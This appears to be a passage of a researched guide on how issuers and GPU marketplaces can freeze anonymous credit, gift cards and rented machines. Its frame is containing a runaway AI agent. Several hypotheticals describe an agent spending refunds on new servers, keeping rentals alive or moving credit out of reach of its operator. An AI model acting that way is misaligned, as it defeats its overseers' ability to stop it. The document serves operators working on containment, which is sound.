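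Researchers are working on anonymous credits that an issuer can cut off more easily. One design, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), keeps a customer's whole balance in a single credential. To spend credits, the customer proves the balance is sufficient without revealing it. The server then issues a replacement credential with the lower balance, which the customer needs for the next request. If the request looks like part of an attack, the server can withhold the replacement, and the customer loses the remaining balance.

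If the attacker in the earlier example had held its 400 credits in one ACT credential, the issuer could have cancelled them all after detecting a single attack, without harming other customers. But the issuer still couldn't cancel them just by knowing the company's name. It would have to wait for a harmful request and recognise it as harmful, and Cloudflare warns that attack patterns may only become visible across many requests. A server can also deduct extra credit for a suspicious request instead of cutting the customer off, so that someone who keeps sending such requests runs out sooner.

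ACT also has practical drawbacks. A customer can't use one credential for two requests at the same time, which is awkward for an agent that sends many in parallel. IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, also requires the issuer and the service to be the same entity. That would suit an AI company selling its own credit but not a shop reselling credit for several companies. Cloudflare has built a public demonstration, but Meunier's *Privacy Pass Reverse Flow*, which describes a general way for servers to send such updates, was still a draft in August 2026.

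### A penalty without a name

Another approach is to penalize abuse. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1988) describes electronic cash that exposes anyone who spends the same coin twice. *ZK API Usage Credits* (Crapis and Buterin, February 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI models, with a second penalty for people who break the provider's usage policy. Davide Crapis leads AI work at the Ethereum Foundation, and Vitalik Buterin co-founded the Ethereum blockchain.

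In the main example, a user deposits 100 USDC (a stablecoin worth about $100) in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The user can then send 500 requests to a model without the provider learning which deposit paid for them. Each request includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. This one shows that the user has made a deposit on the contract's list and that it can cover the request.

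The user numbers the requests 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let D be the deposit, R the total of any refunds and C the most a request can cost. For request number i, the user must prove that (i + 1)·C ≤ D + R. With D = $100 and C = $0.20, a user who gets no refunds can send requests up to number 499. When a request costs less than $0.20, the provider refunds the difference, so the user can send more requests.

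The system uses a line on a graph to catch double spending. Each request number has its own slope a, computed from the number and the user's secret key k. Each request reveals one point on the line y = k + a·x, where x depends on the text of the request. The provider can't find k from one point, but it can if the user spends the same number on two different requests, because that gives it two points on the same line. Real keys are far larger, but suppose k is 7, a is 3, and the two requests have x = 2 and x = 5. The provider receives y = 13 and y = 22, calculates the slope as (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, and finds k = 13 − 3·2 = 7.

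Anyone who recovers k can claim the deposit. The provider can also use k to recognise the user's other requests, including past ones, and reject any new ones. Double spending therefore cancels the user's remaining credit and makes their requests traceable, at least to the deposit.

The proposal adds a second deposit, the policy stake, for violations that may not involve spending anything twice, such as asking for help building a weapon. If the provider finds a violation, it reports the request's one-time identifier to the smart contract, which destroys the stake without anyone needing to learn who the user is. The provider can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to invent violations. The report goes on the public blockchain, where others can see how often the provider destroys stakes and examine any evidence it posts.

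The post doesn't explain how the contract finds the right stake to destroy. The contract receives only the request's identifier, and the design prevents anyone from matching that identifier to a deposit. One solution might be to make users prove, before withdrawing a stake, that none of their requests is on the list of violations. The post also doesn't include a step that cancels the user's remaining credit after a violation. As described, the penalty is a fine, and a rich or reckless user could pay it and continue.

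Readers raised other problems in replies to *ZK API Usage Credits*. One asked what would stop users from deliberately exposing their own key and reclaiming the deposit before the provider collected its payment, and suggested a waiting period. A former Hugging Face engineer argued that response times and lengths could let a provider group requests from the same user. A provider could use such patterns to cut off an abuser, but also to track everyone else. The deposit is also a public transaction, according to another reply, and an exchange's identity records could connect it to a person.

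Developers at Zeko, a blockchain project, have built a demonstration of much of the proposal. It leaves out the rate limits and anonymous penalties, which they said would add complexity and slow the proofs.

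## Gift cards and prepaid payment cards

A gift card bought with cash may have no name attached, much like a blind-signed credit. But the issuer records every code it prints and when a shop sells each card, so it can cancel a card without knowing who holds it. It has to do so before somebody spends the value, which can happen within minutes.

Closed-loop cards work at one merchant or an affiliated group of merchants. Open-loop cards carry the logo of a payment network, such as Visa or Mastercard, and work at unrelated merchants that accept that network's cards. In *§ 1005.20 Requirements for gift cards and gift certificates*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, calls the first type store gift cards and the second general-use prepaid cards. Its rules cover codes sent by email as well as plastic cards. A shopping-centre card can be either type, depending on whether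 it works only in that centre or anywhere that takes the network's cards.

A hosting company that accepts Visa may accept a Visa gift card as payment for a server. A Google Play card works only for eligible items in Google's app store, so it can't be used to rent a server, but it might pay for an app that sells access to an AI model.

### A closed-loop card, from the rack to the app developer

*May v. Google LLC et al* (2024), a lawsuit over scams, gives an unusually clear account of what happens to a Google Play card. The steps below come from the decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court assumed that the plaintiff's description was true in order to decide whether her case could go ahead.

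A gift card on the rack has no value until a cashier activates it, and Google records when that happens. The cleanest way to stop a suspicious card is to refuse to activate it, because nobody has received any value yet.

Once the card is active, anyone who knows the code can redeem it. The issuer can void the code until then. Redemption moves the value into a Google account, so voiding the code no longer helps, and Google has to freeze the balance or close the account instead. Google records which account redeemed each code, so a victim who still has the card can give Google the code it needs to find the money.

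When the account holder buys something, Google allows two hours for cancellation before it processes the charge. It pays the app's developer after the 15th of the following month and keeps a commission of 15 to 30 percent. Suppose a thief redeems a $200 code and spends it all on March 3. There is nothing left in the account to freeze, but Google still holds the full $200 for about six weeks, until it pays the developer $140 to $170 after April 15.

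If the thief also owns the app, Google can keep the money from the thief by withholding the developer's payout. If the developer is an honest company that has already provided access to an AI model, withholding the payout only moves the loss from one victim to another. Google could still ask that company to close the thief's account, which would stop the service.

Issuers give themselves broad powers in such cases. Google's terms let it close accounts and bill a customer's other payment methods if somebody redeems a fraudulently obtained card. Apple's terms, as quoted in *Barrett et al. v. Apple Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), apply even if it merely suspects fraud or a breach of the terms. They let Apple void a card or part of an account balance without notice or refund, cancel orders and suspend the account.

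### An open-loop card that pays for a server

With an open-loop card, the issuer is usually a bank that has no connection with the seller. Suppose somebody uses a $200 Visa gift card to rent a server for a month:

| Step | What happens | What the card's issuer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | A shop sells the card and its till sends the issuer a message | Refuse to activate the card |
| Storage | The $200 stays in the issuer's records | Freeze the balance |
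| Authorisation | The hosting company's bank asks the issuer, through Visa, to approve the purchase | Decline the purchase |
| Settlement | The issuer pays the hosting company's bank, usually within a few days | Very little, because it has already approved the purchase |
| Use | The server runs for the month | Try to reverse the payment through a dispute |

The issuer can't turn off the server at any of these steps. If it freezes the card an hour after approving the purchase, the freeze won't stop that payment, but it would block a renewal charged to the same card.

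A closed-loop issuer often has more control because it runs the shop as well as the card. Apple and Google can freeze a balance, cancel an order and close the customer's account without asking anyone else. An operator who wants to do the same with an open-loop card needs to contact both the issuer and the hosting company.

If the hosting company agrees to return some of the money, the operator should freeze the card before the refund arrives. Merchants normally refund a purchase to the card that paid for it, and an AI agent that still has the card number could spend the refund on another server.

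### When a cardholder disputes a payment for computing

A hosting company can lose a card payment even after it is approved. If a thief pays with a stolen card number, the real cardholder often has about 120 days to dispute the charge and seek a chargeback. The hosting company can accept the loss or contest the chargeback with evidence that the cardholder made the purchase, such as login records or earlier undisputed payments from the same account.

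The hosting company can also stop the server, freeze any credit in the account and refuse further purchases, but it can't take back computing that the customer has already used. In the opening example, $200 of a $300 card payment bought a month of server time and the other $100 bought credit. Suppose the card was stolen and the company learns of the dispute after 27 days. It can keep the $100 of credit, if nobody has spent it, and the remaining three days of server time, worth $20. It can't recover the $180 of computing already used, and if the network upholds the dispute, it also loses the payment for that computing.

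People sometimes dispute charges they don't recognise, which may be purchases by a family member or colleague, so a dispute doesn't prove that the customer stole the card. Switching off every disputed account will take down some innocent customers' websites, but waiting for the network's decision may give a thief weeks of free computing. A reasonable first step is to block new machines at once and give the customer a short deadline to explain the charge, unless the server is already causing harm.

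This route is much weaker for a closed-loop gift card. A victim who bought the card with a credit card could dispute that purchase, but the shop can reply that it supplied a working gift card. The judge in the Google case reasoned similarly about ownership, saying that the victim exchanged her right to the money for a right to the credit on the cards when she bought them.

### How often freezing works

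Apple has warned customers that once they give a scammer the numbers on a card, the funds "will likely be spent" before they can contact Apple or the police. A spokesperson told NBC News in 2016 that Apple could freeze the account and refund a victim who contacted the company before the money was gone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tells people in *Avoiding and Reporting Gift Card Scams* (2023) to keep the card and receipt, report the scam to the card company and ask for their money back.

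US consumers lost $198.8 million to gift card fraud in the first three quarters of 2025, up from $158.4 million in the same period of 2024, according to FTC data reported by the market research firm EMARKETER. The total for all of 2023 was $217 million, according to Stempel's *Google defeats lawsuit over gift card fraud*. If gift card losses continued at the same pace in the fourth quarter of 2025, they made up less than 2 percent of the $15.9 billion in fraud losses reported to the FTC that year.

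These figures count reported losses and don't measure how much issuers later return. Victims who got everything back within an hour may never have filed a report, and those who filed immediately may have recovered the money afterwards, so there is no good estimate of how often freezing succeeds.

Victims can't always act quickly. In some thefts, criminals copy a card's code before anyone buys it, then drain the card once a shopper has paid. The person who receives the card may not try to use it for weeks, and by then there is no balance left to freeze. Money Talks News' *Gift Card Scheme Took an Estimated $14 Million From Shoppers in Texas* (2026) puts the 2025 losses from one such scheme at $14 million in Texas alone.

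The issuer may get a warning much earlier, before the card is sold. In March 2024, a federal court approved a settlement between Apple and people whose cards had been drained by strangers. According to the *Order Granting Final Approval* (2024), someone had tried to redeem each card before it was sold, and Apple had later denied the buyer a refund or replacement. An honest buyer has no reason to enter a code before paying for the card, so such an attempt is good evidence of tampering. If the issuer checks for these attempts at the till, it can refuse activation and the shopper can choose another card.

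Litigation over drained cards continued after that settlement. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Sued Over Unsecured Gift Cards Allowing Third-Party Access* (2025) describes a new proposed class action on behalf of people in the US who have bought cards since January 2020 and received no refund or replacement.

### The scam victims' case against Apple

The most detailed public account of what an issuer might be able to trace comes from a July 2020 lawsuit by a different group of Apple customers, whom scammers had tricked into buying iTunes cards and reading out the codes. The customers alleged that the scammer typically redeemed the code and spent the money in an app the scammer also controlled, and that Apple then paid the scammer as the app's developer.

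The victims alleged that Apple knew or should have known which accounts had redeemed the stolen codes, what those accounts had bought and which developers were due to be paid. They argued that Apple could have suspended the accounts, refused to pay the developers and returned at least its 30 percent commission.

They also alleged that Apple had plenty of time to act. The original complaint, *Barrett et al v. Apple Inc. et al* (2020), put the delay before Apple paid a developer at four to six weeks. According to the amended complaint, Apple kept the whole purchase price until about 45 days after the end of the fiscal month, then either paid the developer 70 percent or kept everything if it saw signs of fraud. On that schedule, Apple would have about 75 days to act on a purchase made on the first day of the month. Yet the victims who contacted Apple reported being told that "there was nothing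 Apple could do" once somebody had redeemed the card.

In June 2022, Judge Edward Davila allowed part of the case to proceed. He held that the victims had not shown that Apple received stolen property, because the scammers completed the theft only when they obtained and redeemed the codes. But California law also prohibits withholding stolen property from its owner, and Davila allowed that claim for four victims who had told Apple about the theft within a week, because Apple had refused to return their money. He also allowed those four to sue for conversion, which means wrongly taking control of someone else's property, but not the victims who had never reported their cards to Apple, according to Law Street Media's *Lawsuit Over Apple Gift Card Scam Partially Dismissed in Court*.

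Apple argued that it was only following its refund policy. Davila rejected this and wrote that by refusing to refund victims, Apple had "prevented them from taking possession of their property", as quoted in iMore's *Apple must face claims it profited from stolen gift card scheme*. He dismissed the claims that Apple committed fraud or helped the scammers. A year later, in *Barrett et al v. Apple Inc. et al* (2023), he also refused to revive the claim that Apple had received stolen property. A company that legitimately receives property isn't liable for receiving it just because a third party's later act makes it stolen.

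Apple settled a class action over iTunes gift card scams for $35 million, Mealey's reported in *Apple Settles ITunes Gift Card Scam Class Suit For $35 Million* (2025). The settlement covered cards bought between January 2015 and July 2020, and the court gave final approval on December 19, 2024, according to Claim Depot's *Apple $35,000,000 iTunes Gift Card Scam Settlement*. Eligible victims could receive up to the full face value of their cards. The court later awarded $11.65 million in lawyers' fees and more than $500,000 in expenses over Apple's objections, Mealey's reported in *More Than $12M In Attorney Fees, Expenses Awarded After Apple Gift Card* (2025).

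The case settled before any court decided whether Apple could have traced and blocked the money as easily as the victims alleged. Apple's terms allowed it to void balances and suspend accounts, so the dispute was mostly about what Apple knew and had to do, and less about whether it was allowed to act.

### The case against Google

Judy May brought a similar case against Google. In April 2021, a scammer posing as a government agent persuaded her to buy five Google Play cards for $200 each and share the codes. She contacted Google the day after she realised what had happened, and learned that the money had already been spent and that Google could do nothing for her.

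May alleged that Google could trace where and when someone bought a card, which account redeemed it and what that account then bought. She argued that because Google pays developers only after the middle of the next month, it could have returned her money instead of passing it on and keeping a commission.

Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed May's claims in November 2024 but let her amend most of them. Freeman held that scammers, not Google, had caused May to buy the cards, and that Google's terms excluded liability for third parties' actions. May also hadn't alleged that the scammers spent the money in apps they controlled, an allegation that was important in the Apple case.

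The two judges disagreed most clearly about what a victim's report proves. Davila accepted that the victims gave Apple direct knowledge of the theft by reporting it. Freeman wanted facts showing that Google had a duty to investigate, or that May's report contained enough information to identify the stolen funds. Google's technical ability to trace a card didn't show that it had done so.

Freeman has a point, because people can also lie about being scammed. If an issuer froze every balance that a caller described as stolen, somebody could sell a gift card, wait for the buyer to redeem it and then reclaim the money. But an issuer could briefly freeze a balance while it checked the card's records, without sending money to the caller. The longer the issuer already holds the developer's payment, the less delay such a check would add.

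May's case survived in part, although news reports at the time described the ruling as a defeat for her. In March 2026, a judge permanently dismissed several of her claims and narrowed the class, but let the conversion-related claims continue, according to *Judge Dismisses All Claims Except Conversion In Google Gift Card Scam Suit* (Mealey's, 2026). Those claims could still lead to a ruling on whether Google must return stolen value that it can trace.

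Reporting a card immediately gives the issuer the best chance of finding a balance to freeze. The report needs enough detail to identify the card: its serial number and code, the receipt, and the time and place of purchase. If the issuer refuses to freeze the card, the report is also the best evidence of what the issuer knew while it still had the money.

### US limits on cancelling a card

Under a Federal Reserve (2010) rule, the money on a gift card can't expire until at least five years after the card is issued or last loaded with money. The issuer can charge inactivity or service fees only after a year without activity, at most once a month, and only if it has clearly disclosed them. States may impose stricter limits (Consumer Compliance Outlook, *Credit CARD Act Requirements for Gift Certificates, Store Gift Cards*).

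Under the rules on expiry and fees, an issuer that sold a card in December 2026 can't let the balance expire in 2027 just because it now objects to anonymous cards. But those rules don't require the issuer to honour a card it has good reason to think is stolen.

The CFPB also excludes several kinds of card from the gift card rules, including cards that a company gives its employees to buy office supplies and other business items. A prepaid card that a company gives an AI agent for business purchases would probably be excluded for the same reason, and the company would have to rely on its contract with the issuer. Promotional cards can expire much sooner than ordinary gift cards, in some cases after one year, according to Wisconsin's consumer protection department, DATCP.

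Reloadable cards that people use like a bank account and that aren't marketed as gifts have different protections under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments. The issuer generally has ten business days to finish investigating a reported error or unauthorised charge, or up to 45 days, and longer in some cases, if it provisionally returns the money in the meantime. A holder who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss is normally liable for no more than $50.

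These error-resolution rules don't cover ordinary gift cards. An issuer can also withhold most of these protections from a reloadable card if it hasn't verified the holder's identity. A buyer who avoids an identity check may therefore have less recourse if a charge is wrong.

### EU rules on blocking and refunds

EU law sets no general minimum validity period for gift cards, but individual countries may. Ireland requires most gift vouchers to stay valid for at least five years. The main EU protections are for electronic money, which includes the balance on many open-loop prepaid cards. Under the 2009 Electronic Money Directive, a holder can ask the issuer to exchange the balance for ordinary money at face value, sometimes minus a fee.

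The EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015) deals more directly with freezing cards. An issuer may block a card over security concerns or suspected fraud if its contract with the holder allows this. It must tell the holder why, if possible before blocking the card and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless doing so would undermine security or break the law. When the reason no longer applies, the issuer must unblock or replace the card.

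If someone else makes a payment without the holder's permission, the issuer normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The issuer can delay the refund if it reasonably suspects the holder of fraud and reports this to the national authority. The directive allows weaker protection for some low-value cards, particularly anonymous ones. The refund rules also don't apply to some electronic money if the issuer can't freeze the account or block the card. This exception could discourage issuers from building better controls, because an issuer that adds a way to freeze balances may also have to refund unauthorised payments.

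Most closed-loop cards fall outside both directives because they work only at one merchant or within a limited network. Their holders rely mainly on national consumer and contract law.

### When the issuer cancels the wrong card

Fraud clauses don't always protect an issuer from liability for its own conduct. In the Apple case, Davila found Apple's disclaimer unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, to the extent that it excused Apple for withholding stolen property. Apple could still disclaim responsibility for what scammers did. A victim could make the same argument against an issuer that freezes a stolen balance and then keeps the money.

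Cancelling valid cards can also be costly. An earlier settlement covered an estimated 287,218 deactivated iTunes cards that customers had bought between September 2007 and December 2009. According to Courthouse News, the cards were worth more than $6 million, or about $21 each. Apple, the retailer Best Buy and the card distributor InComm had to reactivate cards or provide account credit. The judge described this as full recovery for the class, though some customers had waited four years or more for it.

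## GPU marketplaces run by a company

On a GPU marketplace, the owners of machines rent them to strangers through a website. The owner, called the host, may be a data centre or somebody with a few graphics cards at home. The company that runs the website keeps the customers' accounts, holds their credit and passes their commands to the machines, so it can stop the machines even though the hosts own them. People often call these marketplaces peer-to-peer, but that term describes only who owns the machines. Vast.ai, which has more than 10,000 listings, is a useful example because it documents each step of a rental.

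### How a rental works

A customer buys credit from Vast.ai by card or cryptocurrency, then chooses a host's offer, which states the price, hardware and end date. When the customer accepts, those terms become a rental contract, and Vast.ai starts an instance on the host's machine. The instance is usually a container, which keeps one customer's programs separate from everyone else's. Vast.ai deducts the rent from the customer's credit by the second.

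A host can't get out of a contract by changing the offer. In Vast.ai's own example, a host lists a machine with four GPUs at $2.00 per GPU per hour until March 31, and client A rents two of them on January 5. The host later raises the price to $2.50 and moves the end date to June 30, and client B rents the other two. Client A still pays $2.00 until March 31, client B pays $2.50 until June 30, and the host must keep the machine online for both. Withdrawing the offer would only prevent new rentals, so a host who wanted to drop client A on January 6 would still owe twelve weeks of service.

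Vast.ai tells hosts that nothing they do can change an existing contract, but there is an exception. If a host sets a later end date for an offer at the same or a lower price, every current rental on that machine is extended. This doesn't help anyone who wants the machine shut off, and a host who does it for ordinary business reasons might give an unwanted workload several more months. In the example, client A's rental couldn't be extended this way because the host had raised the price.

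Vast.ai stops an instance when its contract expires, so the end date is worth checking. Some rentals may not have one, because an offer that a host lists without an end date stays open indefinitely.

### What the host can do

The host can unplug the machine. This is the fastest way to stop a workload, but it breaks the host's promise to keep the machine available. The host also loses money, because Vast.ai doesn't charge customers for GPU time or storage while a machine is offline. Time offline lowers the machine's reliability score, which helps determine whether Vast.ai marks it as verified. Vast.ai typically favours machines with at least 99.99% uptime, which allows less than an hour offline per year.

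A machine loses verification while it has an active error, and it can also lose verification if Vast.ai detects abuse or a policy violation. A lower score alone doesn't remove verification. Under Vast.ai's *Reserved Instances*, a customer who has paid in advance can withdraw the full remaining balance if the machine falls short of its service commitments and loses verification.

Hosts can reduce the penalty by scheduling a maintenance window. Vast.ai then warns the tenant to save their work, which helps legitimate users but also gives an attacker time to move elsewhere.

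A host who unplugs the machine may only pause the customer's workload. The rental contract continues, and the program may resume when the machine comes back online, because customers can set programs to run whenever the instance starts. To remove a customer permanently, the host needs Vast.ai to end the rental.

Vast.ai asks hosts not to reboot a machine, stop customers' containers or delete their data during a rental unless its support staff tell them to. A host who suspects abuse can send support the evidence and ask for that instruction. The host may well be the first to hear about an attack, because the traffic would appear to come from the host's internet connection. But Vast.ai has no established way for hosts to message customers, so the host can't easily ask the customer about it.

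Customers don't know much about their hosts either. In *Vast.ai*, a review of the marketplace, Nanos, Nishball and Patel found that customers could see a host's country but not its identity. Their test machine was in Czechia, and looking up its internet address suggested two possible hosts. An outsider who traces an attack to a rented machine would face the same uncertainty. Contacting Vast.ai first is usually better than trying to identify the host, because the company's records link the machine to both the host and the customer's account.

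### What Vast.ai can do

Every host runs Vast.ai's software, which carries out commands on the machine. *Vast.ai Documentation* lists commands that customers can send to stop, reboot or destroy an instance. When a customer reboots one, Vast.ai's system stops and restarts the container on the host's machine. The company also stops instances automatically when an account runs out of credit. It is therefore technically able to stop a workload without the host's help, provided the machine is online and the software is working.

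Besides the rental contract, the customer has an agreement with Vast.ai itself, according to the company's *Data Processing Agreement*. Vast.ai's terms of service include rules on acceptable use. Anyone asking Vast.ai to cut off a tenant should explain which rules the tenant broke and give the machine's IP address and the exact time of the activity, because several customers may share one machine and the address alone might identify the wrong one.

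If an AI agent has rented a machine, an operator who still controls the account can stop or destroy the instance without anyone else's agreement. Destroying it permanently deletes its data. Stopping it keeps the data, but anyone with access to the account may be able to start it again. A cautious operator would stop the instance, copy anything needed for an investigation, and then destroy it.

Customers log in to their machines with SSH keys. Vast.ai has one command for deleting a key from the account and another for detaching it from a particular instance. Deleting a key from the account may not detach it from a running instance, so someone who has already logged in could keep access to that machine.

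On Vast.ai's interruptible rentals, another customer can unintentionally stop the work. Customers bid for a machine, and the highest bidder's instance runs while the others pause. A customer who pays the on-demand price takes priority over all bidders. A paused instance can run again if its bid becomes the highest, so being outbid doesn't shut it down permanently.

### What happens when the credit runs out

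Vast.ai updates balances every few seconds. According to its billing page, the company stops an account's instances and disconnects them from their GPUs when the balance reaches $0. The customer can still copy data off the instances, but storage charges continue and push the balance below zero. Vast.ai schedules the instances and data for deletion unless the customer adds credit.

If a customer's balance falls below zero and they have saved a card, Vast.ai charges it periodically to cover the debt, which protects the data and lets the customer resume work later. Otherwise, it destroys the instances and everything on them. Established accounts get a grace period in which the balance can go further below zero, by an amount that increases with the customer's normal daily spending. This only delays the deletion of data and doesn't give a workload extra computing time.

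As with model credits, automatic top-ups can keep an agent's account funded. Removing the saved card would stop the top-ups, but it would also make Vast.ai more likely to delete the data once the balance ran out, including any evidence of what the agent had been doing.

Runpod also rents out GPUs for prepaid credit. It bills every five minutes and stops all of a customer's rented machines, which it calls pods, when the balance reaches $0. If a pod has a network volume, which is storage that outlasts the pod, Runpod keeps the data there. Otherwise, it deletes the pod and nobody can recover the data. An investigator therefore needs to know which kind of storage an agent used before letting its credit run out.

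Runpod also limits how fast a new account can spend. The default limit is $80 an hour, or about $6.67 per five-minute billing interval, though Runpod raises it automatically over time. Runpod attempts automatic top-ups at most once an hour, so with each top-up set to $50, a runaway program can charge the card no more than $50 an hour once the existing balance is spent.

Salad, a similar marketplace, promises only to shut down usage "as soon as possible" once a customer's balance reaches $0. It invoices the customer at the start of the next month for any further charges the workload runs up before the shutdown is complete.

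### Refunds on a prepaid machine

Vast.ai customers can prepay for a particular instance in return for a discount. The prepaid credit is locked to that instance and can't move to another host. Customers can cancel early by destroying the instance, but Vast.ai takes back the discount they have already received.

*Reserved Instances* gives the example of a machine that costs $1 an hour on demand, or $720 for a 30-day month. A customer who prepays for the month gets 20% off and pays $576. After 15 days, $288 of the prepayment is left, and the customer has saved $72, because those days would have cost $360 on demand instead of $288. If the customer cancels then, Vast.ai subtracts the $72 from the remaining $288 and refunds $216.

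In effect, a customer who cancels pays the full on-demand price for the time used. At $24 a day, the refund after t days is $576 − $24·t, which reaches zero on day 24, so a customer who cancelled in the last six days would get nothing back. More generally, a customer who prepays for T days at a discount of d gets no refund after (1 − d)·T days. For a 90-day reservation at 30% off, that is day 63.

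The refund appears on the account's billing page and presumably returns to account credit, since the customer used that to fund the reservation. As with a refund to a prepaid card, the operator should first cut off the agent's access to the money, in this case by revoking the agent's keys. Merely stopping the instance releases the GPU to other customers without producing a refund.

Runpod gives customers a discount if they prepay for a three- or six-month savings plan. If they stop a pod, the plan automatically applies to the next one they start with the same type of GPU. Shutting down an agent's pod therefore leaves the prepaid computing available to anyone who still has access to the account, much like terminating one instance in an AWS Capacity Block.

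### Refunds and transfers of credit

Vast.ai doesn't refund spent credit, but customers can request a refund of unspent credit through the chat on its website. The rules for cryptocurrency are inconsistent. According to one passage on Vast.ai's billing page, the company can refund unspent credit in most cases, except credit bought through Coinbase Commerce, an older payment option. According to another passage, it doesn't refund any credit bought with cryptocurrency. A customer who paid through BitPay or Crypto.com, the current cryptocurrency options, might qualify for a refund under the first passage but not the second. Anyone planning to rely on a refund would be safer getting an answer in writing before paying.

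Other marketplaces have stricter, or at least clearer, refund rules. Runpod doesn't refund or pay out any deposited credit. Hyperbolic's *Billing FAQ* allows refunds of unused deposits for up to 90 days if the customer paid through the payment services Stripe or Link, even if the payment was in cryptocurrency. But from 2026, Hyperbolic no longer lets customers withdraw older deposits they made directly in cryptocurrency.

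Vast.ai also lets customers transfer credit to another user, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid for their model credits. The sender needs only the recipient's email address, and can't reverse the transfer. If an intruder moves $400 to a second account, freezing the first account won't affect the transferred credit. Vast.ai still has a record of both accounts and lists transfers in the customer's transaction history, so it can follow the credit if somebody reports the transfer before the recipient spends it.

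### How other companies can cut off a customer

Runpod, San Francisco Compute and dstack all let themselves end a customer's access, but on different terms:

| | Runpod | San Francisco Compute | dstack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a breach | At any time, upon notice | On 10 days' notice | On certain grounds, such as a security risk or the end of the service |
| For a suspected breach | The same right covers this | Immediately | With or without notice |
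| Unused money | No refund of credit | Refunds for unexcused downtime | Customer forfeits the credit |

Runpod has the simplest right to end a customer's access. ConductAtlas' *Runpod Right to Terminate Without Cause* (2026) quotes a clause that lets it do so "at any time without cause upon notice". An outsider who wants Runpod to stop a machine therefore doesn't have to prove a breach, but Runpod may still want good evidence before it cuts off a paying customer.

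San Francisco Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) let the company or its suppliers suspend a customer immediately if they reasonably believe that the customer has broken the terms, or suspect in good faith that somebody else is using the customer's credentials. The second ground is especially helpful when an intruder or a runaway agent has taken over an account, because it applies even if the account's owner has done nothing wrong. Without such grounds, the company must give 10 days' notice, and a one-week rental would end before then.

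San Francisco Compute's *Terms of Service* (2024) allowed the company to end or suspend an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. The newer terms protect customers better, but they let the company decide whether a breach has occurred.

Customers who lose access have little chance of a refund. San Francisco Compute may refund fees for unexcused downtime if the customer claims by the seventh day of the following month. It owes nothing when a machine works but the customer can't reach it for reasons that aren't the company's fault. After a justified suspension, the company could argue that this rule lets it keep the money. A customer who no longer needs the machines may be able to resell the unused time on the marketplace, but only with the company's permission.

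San Francisco Compute's marketplace works somewhat like a stock exchange. If a customer's order for computing power isn't matched with a seller immediately, it stays open until it is matched or the customer cancels it, and the company sets aside the money. An agent could place an order on Monday, lose its keys on Tuesday and still buy a week of computing on Wednesday. Its operator would have paid for the machines even if the agent couldn't log in to them. The operator should therefore cancel any open orders as well as end current rentals. Under the company's terms, deleting the saved card doesn't cancel active services.

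The last of the three companies, dstack, sells software for managing GPU workloads. It gets its marketplace machines from other cloud companies and charges customers' prepaid credit for their use. Under dstack's *Terms of Service* (2026), it can suspend an account while it investigates a suspected breach, slow down workloads, or end access. If it closes the account, it "may" stop active workloads, so whoever asked for the closure should ask dstack to confirm that the machines are off.

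Customers can also connect dstack to cloud accounts they already have, for example at AWS. They remain the cloud company's customers and pay it directly. Closing the dstack account leaves the AWS account open, and the terms make the customer solely responsible for whatever is in it. An operator has to check the AWS account for machines that an agent started through dstack.

When dstack cuts off a customer, it keeps the unused credit whether or not the customer did anything wrong, unless the law requires otherwise. AWS, by contrast, may owe a large refund if it ends a commitment without cause. It therefore costs dstack little to stop a harmful workload or to cut off a legitimate customer by mistake, and dstack doesn't have to share the results of its investigation.

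On Akash, a blockchain program rather than a company records the lease and controls the payments, so none of these account terms would help.

### What the companies know about their customers

ConductAtlas quotes a Runpod clause that prohibits anyone with a suspended account from opening a new one, whether in their own name, a false name or someone else's. Runpod, like any marketplace, can enforce such a ban only if it recognises the returning customer.

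Under its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Vast.ai may collect information including a customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and payment details. It also collects internet addresses, and compares customers' information to find people who use several accounts or aliases. It keeps some of this information after an account is closed, to prevent fraud and help with investigations. It may give personal information to the authorities in response to a court order, a subpoena or a request for cooperation.

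Customers can decline to provide some of this, though they may lose access to some features. Vast.ai's policy lists card numbers among the details it may collect, but according to its billing page, these go directly to Stripe and Vast.ai never sees them. An investigator with a stolen card number may therefore need Stripe's help to find the Vast.ai account that used it.

San Francisco Compute requires customers to apply for an account and complete onboarding, and each person who uses a company's account must apply separately. That could help an investigator work out which employee rented a machine. But its terms disclaim any warranty about customers' identity, character or conduct. Customers of dstack must provide accurate registration details and keep them current, and dstack can close an account if they are materially wrong.

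A customer can type a false name into a registration form, so collecting a name is much weaker than the KYC checks that some governments have proposed for cloud companies. Even so, if a victim provides the internet address and time of an attack, the marketplace can find the rental and shut it down without knowing whether the name on the account is real.

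## GPU marketplaces run on a blockchain

On Akash, a program on a blockchain does the bookkeeping that a company does on Vast.ai. It accepts a request to start or end a rental only if the right party has signed it with a private key and the request follows the program's rules. Independent hosts own the machines. Stopping a workload may require changing both the record on the chain and what is running on a computer in a data centre, and the record may not always match what the computer is doing.

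### From order to running workload

Akash works as a reverse auction. A tenant describes the computing power it wants and the most it will pay, hosts bid for the job, and the tenant picks a bid. Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* calls the tenant's whole request a deployment. Each deployment contains one or more groups, and a single host runs everything in a group.

| Step | What the chain records | What happens on the host's machine |
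|---|---|---|
| Order | The resources, the tenant's maximum price, the deposit and a fingerprint of the manifest | Nothing yet |
| Bid | The host's address and price | The host holds the resources for the tenant |
| Lease | Who is renting from whom, and at what price | The resources stay reserved |
| Manifest | Nothing new | The host receives the tenant's instructions, downloads the software and starts it |
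| Payment | The price per block and the balance in escrow | The workload runs |

The manifest lists the software to run and its settings. The tenant sends it directly to the host, and the blockchain stores only its hash, a short code computed from the file. An investigator could use the hash to check that a copy of the manifest is genuine, but couldn't read the software's name from the hash alone.

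The chain adds a block, which is a batch of transactions, about every six seconds. Tenants pay in ACT, a credit worth about $1. They buy it by card or get it by burning (permanently destroying) AKT, Akash's own token. In an example from Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, a host charges 0.01 ACT per block, or about $6 an hour ($144 a day). The examples below use that price.

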